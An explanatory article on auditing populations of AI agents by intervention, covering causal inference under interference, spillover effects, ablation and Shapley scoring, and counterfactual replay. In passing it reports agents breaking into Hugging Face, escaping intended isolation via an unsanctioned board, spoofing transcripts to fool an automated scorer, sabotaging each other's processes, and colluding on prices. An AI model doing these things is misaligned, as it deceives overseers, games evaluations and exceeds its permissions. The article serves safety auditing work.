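# Intervention audits of AI agent populations under interference

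## Intervention audits and interference between agents

In an intervention audit, an auditor changes something about one or more AI agents and measures what happens. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The auditor might remove an agent, dictate one of its actions or replace its underlying model, then count how often the system leaks data or breaks a safety rule. When an agent works alone, this is an ordinary experiment.

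Agents increasingly work alongside one another in shared codebases and markets. An agent population is a set of agents that run at the same time and can influence one another, so changing one agent can alter what the others do. Statisticians call it interference when one unit's outcome depends on interventions made on other units. An audit under interference still produces a number, but that number depends on what every other agent was doing at the time, and it may not measure the effect the auditor meant to measure.

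### Why auditors intervene

Published explanations of agent failure commonly start with reading logs, which takes fewer resources than running interventions. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe the usual procedure, in which researchers collect finished transcripts and a person or a language model reads each one and names what went wrong. They object that such a label cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The developers of MAST, a list of 14 failure modes drawn from 150 transcripts, noticed that failures to verify work are also common in successful runs. A missing check in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure.

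Pakhomov and Nijkamp also used ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs under attack, to study which route delivers the malicious content that leads agents into unsafe actions. Responses from outside services carried it in 84.9% of the successful attacks, which is close to that route's 84.6% share of the labelled test tasks. After they adjusted for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio between service responses and local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Because that interval includes 1, they could not determine from the logs which route was more dangerous.

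Logs can also be false. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully spoofed parts of the transcript, for example by running a different command from the one recorded. The spoofing was small in scale, and where the agents gave a reason, it was to fool an automated scorer rather than human readers, though a human reader would have seen the same false entries.

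In an intervention audit, the auditor compares runs with and without an event instead of relying on a reader's judgement of its effect. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives a formula for this comparison: $\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing])$, where $\tau$ is a run, $e_i$ is one event in it and $U$ scores the result. The auditor deletes or neutralizes the event, reruns from that point and subtracts the new score from the original. Because agents choose their steps partly at random, one rerun is not enough. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples the suspect step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

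The usual interventions are these:

- Ablation removes an agent from the system.
- A forced action fixes what an agent does at one step, whatever it would have chosen. CausalFlow, a debugging method, replaces a suspect step with a feasible alternative and checks whether failure turns into success.
- Model replacement keeps the agent's role and puts another model behind it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers did this to whole groups of agents that were building a computer game. Groups running on the two oldest models left much of their code unmerged.
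- A prompt change alters the agent's instructions. In the same game experiment the researchers also tried a prompt with fixed team roles and one that made a single agent the chief executive. Neither made much difference.
- Removal of a message deletes something the agent would have read. Auditors can also rewrite the record instead of cutting it. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers replaced part of the history of an 80-round social dilemma with invented cooperative rounds, and one model's cooperation rate went from 6.9% to 97.4%.

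### Potential outcomes and the assumption of no interference

The standard language for such comparisons comes from agriculture. Splawa-Neyman (1923), in *Essay on Principles. Section 9*, imagined a table with a row for each plot of a field and a column for each crop variety. Each cell holds the yield that the plot would give if sown with that variety. A farmer can sow only one variety on a plot, so the harvest reveals only one cell per row. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in the textbook chapter *Causality*, call the entries potential outcomes and define a causal effect as a comparison of potential outcomes for the same unit at the same moment.

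Two columns of potential outcomes are enough for two treatments only if a unit's potential outcomes do not depend on the treatments other units receive, and if each treatment has only one version. Donald Rubin named these two conditions the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.

The part about versions is easy to violate with hosted models. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, compared copies of a model that had talked to one another with copies that had not. For DeepSeek-V3, one of their six models, the provider's identifier differed between the two sets of runs, and nobody had recorded the exact revisions. Any difference between those two sets could therefore come partly from a change in the model.

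The part about other units is the assumption of no interference. Imbens and Rubin illustrate it with two people who both have headaches and may each take an aspirin. If they are in different places, each person has two potential outcomes. If they share a room and one person's complaining can prolong the other's headache, each person's outcome also depends on whether the other took an aspirin. There are then four possible assignments (both, neither, only the first person, only the second), so each person has four potential outcomes and six pairs of outcomes that someone could compare and call "the effect of aspirin".

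The same counting applies to agents. Write $z_i = 1$ if agent $i$ receives the intervention and $z_i = 0$ if it does not. The full list $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_n)$ is the assignment, and $y_i(z)$ is the outcome of agent $i$ under that assignment. Because agents act partly at random, $y_i(z)$ can be read as a probability, such as the probability that agent $i$ breaks a rule. With $n$ agents there are $2^n$ assignments, which is 1,024 for ten agents and about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ for a hundred. A run, which is one complete execution of the population, shows the outcomes under one assignment. If the auditor can switch the intervention on and off over time, the number of assignments grows to $2^{N(T+1)}$ for $N$ units observed at $T+1$ points in time (Shirani, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?*).

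Randomization alone does not solve the problem of interference. It makes the selection of an assignment fair, but does not reduce the number of assignments the auditor never observes. Karwa and Airoldi (2018), in *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification*, describe an "explosion of potential outcomes" and conclude that causal inference under arbitrary interference is impossible without a model of those outcomes. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, make much the same point about experimental design. If every assignment could affect every unit in a unique way, an experiment would provide no meaningful way to estimate the average effect of any particular condition. The analyst therefore has to judge which assignments are equivalent for a given agent by deciding which part of the assignment,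 called the agent's exposure, matters to that agent.

Researchers in other fields encountered interference long before AI agents existed. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) traces its recognition back at least to work by Ross in 1916. Vaccines are the classic case, because vaccinating one person also helps protect the people they might otherwise infect. In agricultural field trials, fertilizer leaches from one plot into the next, so researchers left unfertilized "guard rows" between plots to prevent this. Patients in some early AIDS drug trials shared their tablets with patients who feared they were getting a placebo. Later, researchers working on social networks studied interference for its own sake. Aronow and Samii, for example, analysed a school experiment to see whether a programme against conflict affected the friends of the students who joined it.

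### How agents interfere with one another

Guard rows between field plots work because the experimenter knows how fertilizer travels. Among agents, an effect can spread by several routes and travel far along them. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) covers work on multi-agent decision problems in which one agent's action changes the outcome mostly through how the other agents later respond.

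Messages are the obvious way for one agent to affect another. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI intended the agents to be fully isolated from one another, but according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had set up through an internal package repository. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents became more capable by using exploits that others had posted there. An auditor who assumed there was no interference because the system was designed to prevent it would have been wrong.

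Agents can interfere with each other through shared records and memory without conversing. An agent that edits a file, a database or a common notebook changes what the next agent reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one repository. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each came with a correctly repaired repository, but 36.5% when they inherited the repository as earlier work had left it. Interference also occurred on a shared machine when Anthropic researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents mistook the resulting disruption for sabotage and began to disable each other's accounts and kill each other's processes.

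Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages, by competing for a limited resource or responding to a common price. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue of finite capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests yielded 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic also set up a market in which three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. They still matched prices to the penny when they had no direct channel, because each could see the public listings.

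Shared graders and monitors are the least visible link between agents. The agents on the unsanctioned board had many different tasks, but they expected the same automated scorer to grade them all, so a trick that worked for one could work for hundreds. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn how the scorer behaved. A shared monitor can connect agents that never exchange anything. Suppose human reviewers can read 50 alerts a day. If a new prompt makes some agents trigger many more alerts, the reviewers have less time for alerts from other agents, and an agent whose prompt didn't change becomes less likely to be caught.

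Copies of one model in the same situation tend to act alike whether or not they influence one another, so similar behaviour is not itself a sign of interference. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Behaviour that comes from interference can look identical in a log to behaviour that comes from a shared model and situation. An auditor can distinguish them by changing one agent and checking whether the others behave differently. Agents that do interact share a history, so Zheng and colleagues treat the whole run, rather than each agent in it, as the independent observation.

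### Own, spillover and whole-population effects

When outcomes depend on the full assignment, "the effect of the intervention" can mean several things. We write $z_{-i}$ for the treatments of all agents except $i$.

The own effect is the change in an agent's outcome when its own treatment changes and the treatment of the others stays fixed:

$$y_i(1, z_{-i}) - y_i(0, z_{-i})$$

The spillover effect is the change in its outcome when the others' treatment changes, say from $z'_{-i}$ to $z_{-i}$, and its own stays fixed:

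$$y_i(z_i, z_{-i}) - y_i(z_i, z'_{-i})$$

The whole-population effect is the average outcome if every agent receives the treatment minus the average if none does:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, y_i(1, \ldots, 1) - y_i(0, \ldots, 0) \,\right]$$

These effects go by different names. Much of the literature calls the own effect "direct" and the spillover effect "indirect". Ogburn and VanderWeele avoid both words, because in causal diagrams a direct effect is one that bypasses some intermediate variable. Their caution applies to agents because the own effect holds the other agents' treatment fixed but leaves them free to react to agent $i$, and their reactions may affect it in turn. The review *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) calls the whole-population effect the "global average treatment effect" or "total treatment effect". It defines the indirect effect from the sender's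 side, as the effect of one unit's treatment on other units' outcomes, whereas *Causal inference under interference* (2025) defines it from the receiver's side, as the effect of other units' treatment on a unit that stays untreated.

An invented example makes the differences concrete. A population has 100 agents, and the treatment is a new prompt. Agent $i$ breaks a certain rule with probability

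$$y_i(z) = 0.05 + 0.10\, z_i + 0.30\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the treated share of the other 99 agents. The extreme cases are:

| | None of the other 99 treated | All of the other 99 treated |
|---|---|---|
| Agent $i$ untreated | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Agent $i$ treated | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The own effect is 0.10, the difference between the two rows in either column. The full spillover effect is 0.30, the difference between the two columns in either row. The whole-population effect is 0.40, the difference between the top left and bottom right cells. The new prompt therefore raises the expected number of rule-breaking agents from 5 to 45.

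Giving the prompt to one agent raises that agent's own probability by 0.10 and that of each other agent by 0.30/99, or about 0.003. No audit of realistic size would detect a change of 0.003 in a single agent, but summed over the 99 other agents it comes to 0.30, three times the effect on the agent that got the prompt. In *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, Hu, Li and Wager (2021) prove that, in general, when each unit receives the treatment independently at random, the average direct and indirect effects add up to the rate at which the average outcome rises with the probability of treatment. Here that rate is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

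Suppose an auditor runs the usual experiment, giving the prompt to 50 agents at random and comparing them with the other 50. A treated agent has 49 treated peers and breaks the rule with probability 0.298. An untreated agent has 50 treated peers and breaks it with probability 0.202. The difference, about 0.097, is a good estimate of the own effect, but it is less than a quarter of the effect of giving everyone the prompt. The spillover raises both groups almost equally, so the subtraction removes nearly all of it. The online textbook chapter *Interference and Spillover Effects* shows the same pattern in a simulation on a random network of about 4,000 units. The simulation set the effect of treating everyone rather than no one at 2.5, but the simple difference between treated and untreated units averaged 1.0 over 300 repetitions.

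The invented 100-agent example is linear, which makes it simpler than most real populations. Every agent counts equally for every other, and the own effect is 0.10 whatever the other agents do. In Imbens and Rubin's vaccine example, the own effect varies with how many others are treated. A perfect vaccine protects you if nobody else has had it, but does nothing if everyone else has, because no one is left to infect you. An auditor who reports an own effect in such a case also has to report how many of the others were treated when it was measured.

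## What removing or overriding one agent measures

The simplest intervention audit changes one agent and leaves the rest of the population alone. Write $V(S)$ for the expected outcome of the whole system when the agents in the set $S$ receive the intervention and all the others keep their usual settings. The outcome might be the number of leaks in a run or the share of agents that break a rule. $V(\varnothing)$ is the usual outcome, and the effect of changing agent $i$ alone is

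$$\delta_i = V(\{i\}) - V(\varnothing)$$

The other agents keep their usual prompts, models and tools, but their behavior may change. If the auditor removes a code reviewer, the programmers may test their own work more carefully, or the agent that merges code may wait for an approval that never comes. $\delta_i$ includes all such reactions, so an auditor who held the other agents' actions fixed would measure a different quantity.

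This is a causal effect because the two terms describe the same population and differ only in what the auditor did to agent $i$. Operators often want to know what will happen if they remove or patch this agent and change nothing else, and this effect measures that. It does not measure the effect of changing every agent of that kind, the agent's share of the blame for a failure, or the effect the agent would have in a different population.

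To estimate $\delta_i$, the auditor runs the population many times with the change and many times without it, then takes the difference between the two averages. Both sets of runs must start from the same state. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a text log may not be enough to restore that state, because of hidden variables, irreversible operations and outside services that change. In those cases the auditor needs the random seeds and a snapshot of the environment.

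The outcome also has to mean the same thing in both conditions, which takes some care with ablation. Suppose one of ten agents breaks a rule. If the auditor removes one of the other nine, the share of rule-breakers rises from 10% to about 11%, even though no agent has behaved differently. Counting violations per run avoids this problem.

### One agent among a hundred

Take again the invented population of 100 agents, in which giving the new prompt to a single agent raises that agent's own probability of breaking the rule by 0.10 and each of the others' by 0.30/99. The expected share of rule-breakers in the population therefore rises by

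$$\delta_i = \frac{0.10 + 99 \times 0.30/99}{100} = 0.004$$

Such a small change is expensive to detect. Suppose the share of rule-breakers varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is about what 100 agents acting independently would produce by chance. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of finding the effect, the auditor needs

$$2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{0.02}{0.004}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

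runs with the change and as many without it. Testing all 100 agents against one shared baseline would take almost 40,000 runs. By contrast, giving the prompt to everyone raises the share from 0.05 to 0.45, which would be obvious after a few runs of each kind.

The auditor could save runs by measuring only the agent that gets the prompt. About 140 runs per condition would be enough to detect the rise in that agent's own rate from 0.05 to 0.15. But the auditor would miss the three quarters of the effect that falls on the other agents.

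The 100 single-agent effects add up to 100 × 0.004 = 0.40, which equals the whole-population effect because the example is linear: each additional prompt adds the same amount however many agents already have it. In general, the sum of the single-agent effects on the population's average is the slope of that average with respect to the probability of treatment, measured where nobody is treated. This is the limiting case of the theorem in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* that links the direct and indirect effects to small changes in that probability. An auditor who uses this slope to predict what happens when everyone is treated assumes that the slope stays constant as more agents are treated.

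### Redundant monitors and copying thresholds

Suppose agents attempt a leak in 20% of runs, and two monitors check every message with the same rule. Either one is enough to stop the leak. If the auditor removes only one monitor, the other still catches every attempt, and the leak rate stays at zero. If the auditor removes both, the leak rate rises to 20%. An operator who took the results of removing each monitor separately as evidence that neither was needed might retire both.

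The same monitor has an effect of zero in a system with a second monitor and 20 percentage points in a system without one. A single-agent effect measured in a test population may therefore not hold in a deployed population with different members.

Single-agent effects also can't be treated as shares of blame, because they may not sum to 100%. For the monitors, the shares would sum to zero, although together the monitors prevent every leak. The shares can also sum to more than 100%. Suppose a leak happens in every run and requires one agent to fetch a confidential file and another to send it out. Removing either agent prevents the leak, so each agent's share is 100% and the two shares sum to 200%.

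Copying can hide an effect in a similar way. Suppose that ten of 100 agents use a forbidden shortcut on their own initiative, and that each of the other 90 adopts it after seeing at least five agents use it. In a normal run, all 100 end up using it. If the auditor removes one of the ten and starts again, the remaining nine are still enough to trigger the copying, and all 99 agents use the shortcut. Removing any other single agent also makes no difference. But if the auditor removes six of the ten, only four agents start using the shortcut and nobody copies them. If the auditor instead removes all ten halfway through a run, after the copying has happened, the other 90 keep using the shortcut.

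The same threshold can make a dangerous action look harmless. In a population where no agent uses the shortcut unprompted, forcing one agent to use it produces one user, but forcing five produces 100. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) includes outcome models with thresholds or contagion among the standard kinds used in research on interference.

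To find effects like these, the auditor has to change several agents at once. A population of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs and many more groups of three or more, so testing them all is rarely practical. The auditor can start with groups that share a function, such as all the monitors. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes a method called ContextCite, which similarly removes several passages at once from the text that a single model reads. It removes random combinations of passages and fits a simple linear model to the results. The combinations reveal redundancy that removing one passage at a time would miss.

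### Flipping a coin for each agent

Testing agents one by one takes many runs, so an auditor may prefer to flip a coin for each agent, give the new prompt to those that get heads, and compare the two groups within the same run. Karwa and colleagues explain that, under interference, this comparison estimates an agent's own effect, averaged over the mixtures of treated and untreated peers that the coin flips produce.

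In the invented population, that average is 0.10, not 0.40, because the spillover raises both groups' rates almost equally.

In that example, the own effect is 0.10 regardless of which other agents have the prompt. Suppose instead that it were 0.10 when no other agent had the prompt and rose linearly to 0.30 when all of them did. Assigning the prompt by fair coin flips would then give an estimate of about 0.20, and giving each agent a 90% chance of getting it would give about 0.28. Giving the prompt to one agent alone would change that agent's rate by 0.10. Karwa and colleagues prove that the average own effect is the same for every way of assigning treatment if own and spillover effects are additive.

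Assigning treatment by coin flip also rarely treats an agent while leaving all its neighbours untreated, as a single-agent audit does. With fair coins, this happens to an agent with ten neighbours once in every 2,048 assignments on average.

Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, asked what experimenters can learn from such a comparison when they do not know which units influence which. They first define the effect for one unit while the treatments of all the others stay at some particular assignment. Averaging over units gives one number for each assignment. They then average those numbers over all the assignments that the experiment could have produced, which gives the expected average treatment effect:

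$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\{y_i(1, Z_{-i}) - y_i(0, Z_{-i})\big\}\right]$$

Here $Z_{-i}$ is the random list of treatments that the other units receive. Without interference, $\tau$ is the ordinary average treatment effect.

Their main result is that the usual estimators approach $\tau$ as the population grows, even if the experimenter ignores interference, provided there isn't too much of it. To measure the amount, they count two units as linked if some unit's treatment affects both of them. Let $d$ be the average number of units linked to each unit, counting the unit itself. With no interference $d = 1$, and when all pairs are linked $d = n$. Under coin-flip assignment, the error shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$, so $d$ may grow with the population as long as $d/n$ approaches zero.

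For example, if 1,000 agents work in separate teams of ten and influence only their teammates, $d = 10$ and $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.1, compared with about 0.03 without interference. Interference makes the comparison less precise, but adding teams improves the precision. If all 1,000 agents read one message board and each post can affect every reader, $d = 1{,}000$ and $\sqrt{d/n}$ stays at 1 however many agents join. A single coordinator whose treatment affects everyone has the same effect, because it links every pair of agents even if no other agent influences anybody.

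Suppose a new prompt lowers a worker's rate of rule-breaking by 0.20 if the coordinator also has the prompt, but raises it by 0.20 if the coordinator does not. If a fair coin decides whether the coordinator gets the prompt, the expected effect is zero. But any single run will give an estimate near −0.20 or +0.20, however many workers it includes. Averaging over repeated runs with new coin flips will bring the estimate closer to zero. Auditors of AI agents can often repeat runs this way, unlike experimenters who have only one human population.

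The estimate can be accurate even when all agents influence each other. In the 100-agent population, every agent affects every other, but the comparison still comes close to the own effect because the spillover is nearly the same for all of them. Sävje and colleagues prove only that when $d$ is too large, some pattern of outcomes exists for which the estimators fail, whatever the design.

They also give a case in which each unit's outcome is the number of treated units. For example, suppose each agent with a new prompt adds one second to a shared queue. If 50 of 100 agents have the prompt, all 100 wait 50 seconds, so the difference between agents with and without it is zero. But the own effect is one second, and the whole-population effect is 100 seconds. An auditor who looked only at the difference would report that the prompt had no effect on waiting times.

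Even when the estimate is sound, the reported margin of error may be too small, because conventional formulas leave out the dependence that interference creates between outcomes. Sävje and colleagues propose, as one remedy, multiplying the estimated variance by the largest number of links any unit has. For agents in teams of ten, this makes the standard error about 3.2 times as large.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

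Developers often want a score for each agent, either to find the one responsible for a failure or to decide which one to improve. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, put the common scores into a single formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_i(S)\,\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

Each bracket is the effect of changing agent $i$ when the agents in $S$ have already changed. The weights $w_i(S)$ determine how much each effect counts. A positive score means that intervening on agent $i$ raises the outcome.

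Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the empty set, so its score is $\delta_i$. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, spreads the weight over all the sets, with the same total weight for each set size:

$$w_i(S) = \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}$$

For the two redundant monitors, leave-one-out gives each a value of zero. The Shapley value averages the effect of removing a monitor while the other is present (zero) and after the other has been removed (20 percentage points), so each gets 10. For the agents that fetch and send a file, each gets half of the leak. Shapley values always add up to the effect of changing every agent, which makes them look like shares of blame, but each is an average over many populations that operators may never run. Leave-one-out gives the relevant number for an operator who plans to retire one monitor. Retiring both has an effect of 20 points,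 and measuring that requires a test with both removed.

Lu and colleagues insist that a score always depends on the choice of weights, outcome and intervention. They compared four interventions in teams of four or five specialized agents, some with an extra agent as orchestrator. The teams crafted items in Minecraft, did office tasks, researched on the web and solved programming problems. The agents worked independently, as peers, under an orchestrator, or under an orchestrator with direct links between the workers. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4. The table gives the Shapley results over every combination of agent and team structure.

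| Intervention | What happens to the agent | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ablation | The experimenters remove it and run the team again | Negative in 91% of cases |
| Introspective removal | A language model predicts the result of removing it, without a new run | Predicted effects typically larger than those of real ablation |
| Model replacement | It keeps its role, prompt and tools but runs on GPT-OSS-120B | Mostly small; positive in 46% of cases |
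| Prompt optimization | It keeps its model but gets an automatically improved prompt | Positive in 61% of cases |

The same agent could have a large effect on success under one intervention and almost none under another. In the programming teams without an orchestrator, removing the coder (the only agent able to edit the solution) lowered the success rate by more than 0.6 on the Shapley measure, while improving its prompt raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03. Removing an orchestrator lowered success by between 0.16 and 0.34, but giving it another model changed success by no more than 0.04. Ablation partly measures whether the team can still function without the role, so a large score does not show how well the agent was doing its job.

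For the same reason, ablation is a poor guide to which agent a developer should improve. Lu and colleagues optimized the prompt of one agent per team. The average success rate was 44.2% when they chose the agent by its ablation score and 48.0% when they chose it by its leave-one-out score for prompt optimization.

Results also depended on how the agents were organized. On the programming problems, prompt optimization raised success by as much as 8 to 10 percentage points when the agents worked independently or under an orchestrator, but by no more than 2 when they worked as peers. The results of model replacement depended on the substitute model. In a separate test with five smaller models, the ranking of agents changed with the substitute. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, took so few useful actions that replacing an agent with it had much the same effect as removing the agent.

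Leave-one-out needs $n + 1$ evaluations, one for each agent and one for the unchanged team, whereas an exact Shapley value needs about $2^n$. In these experiments, leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The two methods usually ranked the agents similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 for ablation (1 would mean the same order). Agreement was high when a team had one indispensable member.

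It was much lower in the office teams without an orchestrator, at 0.50 for independent agents and 0.10 for peers. Two agents in those teams had identical roles in customer records and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. Leave-one-out scored most agents near zero, while Shapley values counted what they contributed to smaller teams. This is the redundant-monitor problem in a real system. The choice of method made little practical difference when the goal was only to choose which agents to change. But these teams had at most six agents and were built to complete tasks. Leave-one-out is more likely to miss something important in a safety system, where designers add redundancy on purpose.

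### Asking a language model to predict an ablation

Introspective removal is attractive because it is cheap. Evaluating every possible subset of a Minecraft team cost about $264 with real ablations and about $7 with a language model as judge. Lu and colleagues compared the judges' predictions with the results of actually removing the agents.

On individual Minecraft tasks, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge expected the reduced team to succeed and it failed. In an audit, that error makes an agent look dispensable when it is not. The judges often ranked the subsets in roughly the right order but predicted success rates far too high. For Minecraft teams whose workers communicated only through an orchestrator, the judges' rank correlations with real ablation were between 0.67 and 0.80. Yet $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when guessing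 the average every time would do better, ranged from about −12 to −39. When the workers under an orchestrator could also contact each other directly, even the judges' rankings barely matched real ablation, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.14.

The judges did best on programming problems when the agents worked independently, with $R^2$ between 0.79 and 0.96. The answer was easy to guess there because a team without the coder could not solve anything. They did worst on web research by independent agents, where they tended to rank the subsets in reverse order.

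More capable judges were not reliably better, and GPT-5.4 often did worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Using a detailed rubric, revising the answer or voting over several attempts did not consistently help. Random variation in the real ablations doesn't explain the whole gap between predicted and real results. Rank correlations between repeated ablations of the Minecraft teams were 0.76 to 0.86, while those between GPT-5-mini's predictions and the real results ranged from −0.08 to 0.74, depending on the team structure. Later models may predict better, but an auditor would have to check their predictions against real ablations before relying on them.

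### An audit in which accuracy and ethics came apart

The choice of outcome can change an audit's result as much as the choice of intervention. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a system in which AI agents act out a medical consultation. A primary care doctor assigns the case, specialists discuss it, and a lead physician summarizes their views. One reviewer records the reasoning for future cases, and another checks the conclusion for safety and ethics. All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini.

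The researchers replaced the model behind one role at a time with Qwen 3.5 (27B). They measured diagnostic accuracy on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and ethical reasoning on 200 medical ethics questions, half of them open-ended.

Ranking the agents by their effect on accuracy gives nearly the reverse of ranking them by their effect on ethics. Replacing the specialists' model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain of any role. The safety reviewer was an exception, because replacing its model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08. An audit that measured only accuracy would not have shown that the specialists' model was lowering the ethics score.

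The researchers then replaced three models at once, those used by the specialists, the primary care doctor and the reviewer who records the reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy stayed the same. Replacing only the specialists' model had raised the ethics score by 6 points, so the gains from replacing single models were not additive. Chance could account for some of this because the tests had so few questions. A change of 0.01 in accuracy is one question out of 100, and 4 points on the ethics test are eight questions out of 200. When the researchers removed the three agents instead of replacing their models, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points.

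## Freezing the other agents or letting them respond

Removing an agent or replacing its model changes a whole run, while forcing an action changes only one step, often in a run that has already been recorded. The auditor must then decide whether the other agents repeat their recorded actions after that step (open-loop replay) or see the changed situation and decide again (closed-loop replay).

Under either procedure, an auditor can leave the events before the forced action unchanged. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes a method called C3 that fixes the history up to one agent's decision, samples alternative messages or actions, and measures what happens afterward. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining collective behavior, overrides one agent's actions for the whole run while the others respond. Those responses come from a learned model of the system, so an auditor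 would first have to check the model against the real agents.

### A planner and a reviewer

Suppose a planner chooses between a quick plan and a cautious plan for moving customer data, and a reviewer can check the plan before it runs. The probability of a leak depends on both agents:

| | Reviewer checks | Reviewer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Quick plan | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cautious plan | 0.05 | 0.20 |

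The reviewer checks every quick plan but lets cautious plans through unchecked. In the recorded run, the planner chose the quick plan and the reviewer checked it. The auditor now forces the planner to choose the cautious plan.

In open-loop replay, the recorded check stays in place, and the forced action lowers the leak probability from 0.10 to 0.05. In closed-loop replay, the reviewer skips the check, and the same action raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20.

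The relevant result depends on what the operator plans to do. Telling the planner to be more cautious, and changing nothing else, would raise the leak rate by 10 percentage points. If the operator also makes the check compulsory, the reviewer can no longer react to the plan, so the open-loop result applies and the leak rate would fall by 5 points.

Open-loop replay can also create situations that would never arise in a real run. A recorded approval may quote a plan that no longer exists, or a recorded edit may refer to a file that nobody created. These mismatches tend to accumulate as the replay goes on.

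### Total, path-specific and agent-specific effects

Closed-loop replay gives the full effect of an action but doesn't show how much of that effect passed through other agents. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) set out to measure that part in *Agent-Specific Effects*. They model a run as a sequence of states. At each step, every agent picks an action with probabilities that depend on the state, and the actions help determine the next state. Each action and each state also has its own noise variable, which represents chance, so fixing all the noise values fixes the whole run.

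Their main example is a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. The total counterfactual effect of recommending treatment E instead is

$$\text{TCFE}_{a}(y \mid \tau) = P(y_{a} \mid \tau) - P(y \mid \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the recorded run, $a$ is the alternative action, $y$ is the outcome of interest and $y_a$ is that outcome under the alternative action. Because both terms are conditional on $\tau$, the patient and the clinician keep whatever luck is consistent with the recorded events. The second term is simply 1 or 0, since the outcome is known. Closed-loop replay with fresh randomness instead gives an average over new luck.

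A large total effect does not show that E is the better treatment, because recommending E might have prompted the clinician to override the AI and choose another treatment that saved the patient.

One way to isolate the clinician's part is to use a path-specific effect, which counts only the influence that passes along chosen arrows of a causal diagram. The clinician sees recommendation E, but the patient receives C unless the clinician overrides the recommendation. The AI's later recommendations stay as recorded. This measure fails for a clinician who ignores the AI and looks only at the patient. Treatment E could change the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions, but the diagram blocks that route, so the effect is always zero. Unblocking the route creates the opposite error, because a clinician who never overrides the AI can then appear to transmit an effect.

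The agent-specific effect avoids both errors by comparing three hypothetical worlds:

1. The AI recommends E and everyone responds. The analyst notes what the clinician does from then on.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did. The analyst notes the AI's later actions, which for a recorded run are simply those in the log.
3. The AI recommends C, but the clinician takes the actions from world 1 and the AI takes its later actions from world 2.

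The clinician-specific effect is the probability of the outcome in world 3 minus its value in the recorded run. The same definition works for any group of agents.

In world 3 of the planner example, the planner uses the quick plan, but the reviewer skips the check, as it would after a cautious plan. The leak probability is 0.40, so the effect through the reviewer is +30 points. An auditor could create this world by forcing both actions. This is harder when agents act partly at random, because the auditor then has to know what the reviewer would have done with the same random draws.

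### Why more runs cannot settle the question

A quantity is identifiable if the causal diagram and the observable probabilities determine its value. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects are not identifiable in general, even with experimental data, when the outcome comes more than one step after the action.

To see why, suppose a reviewer checks half of all quick plans and half of all cautious plans. The reviewer may always treat the two kinds alike, so that whenever it checks a quick plan, it would also have checked a cautious one. Or it may always treat them oppositely, so that it would have let the cautious plan through. Both possibilities predict that the reviewer checks 50% of each kind of plan in every experiment. The auditor sees only the response to the plan the reviewer actually received, and so cannot tell which possibility is true.

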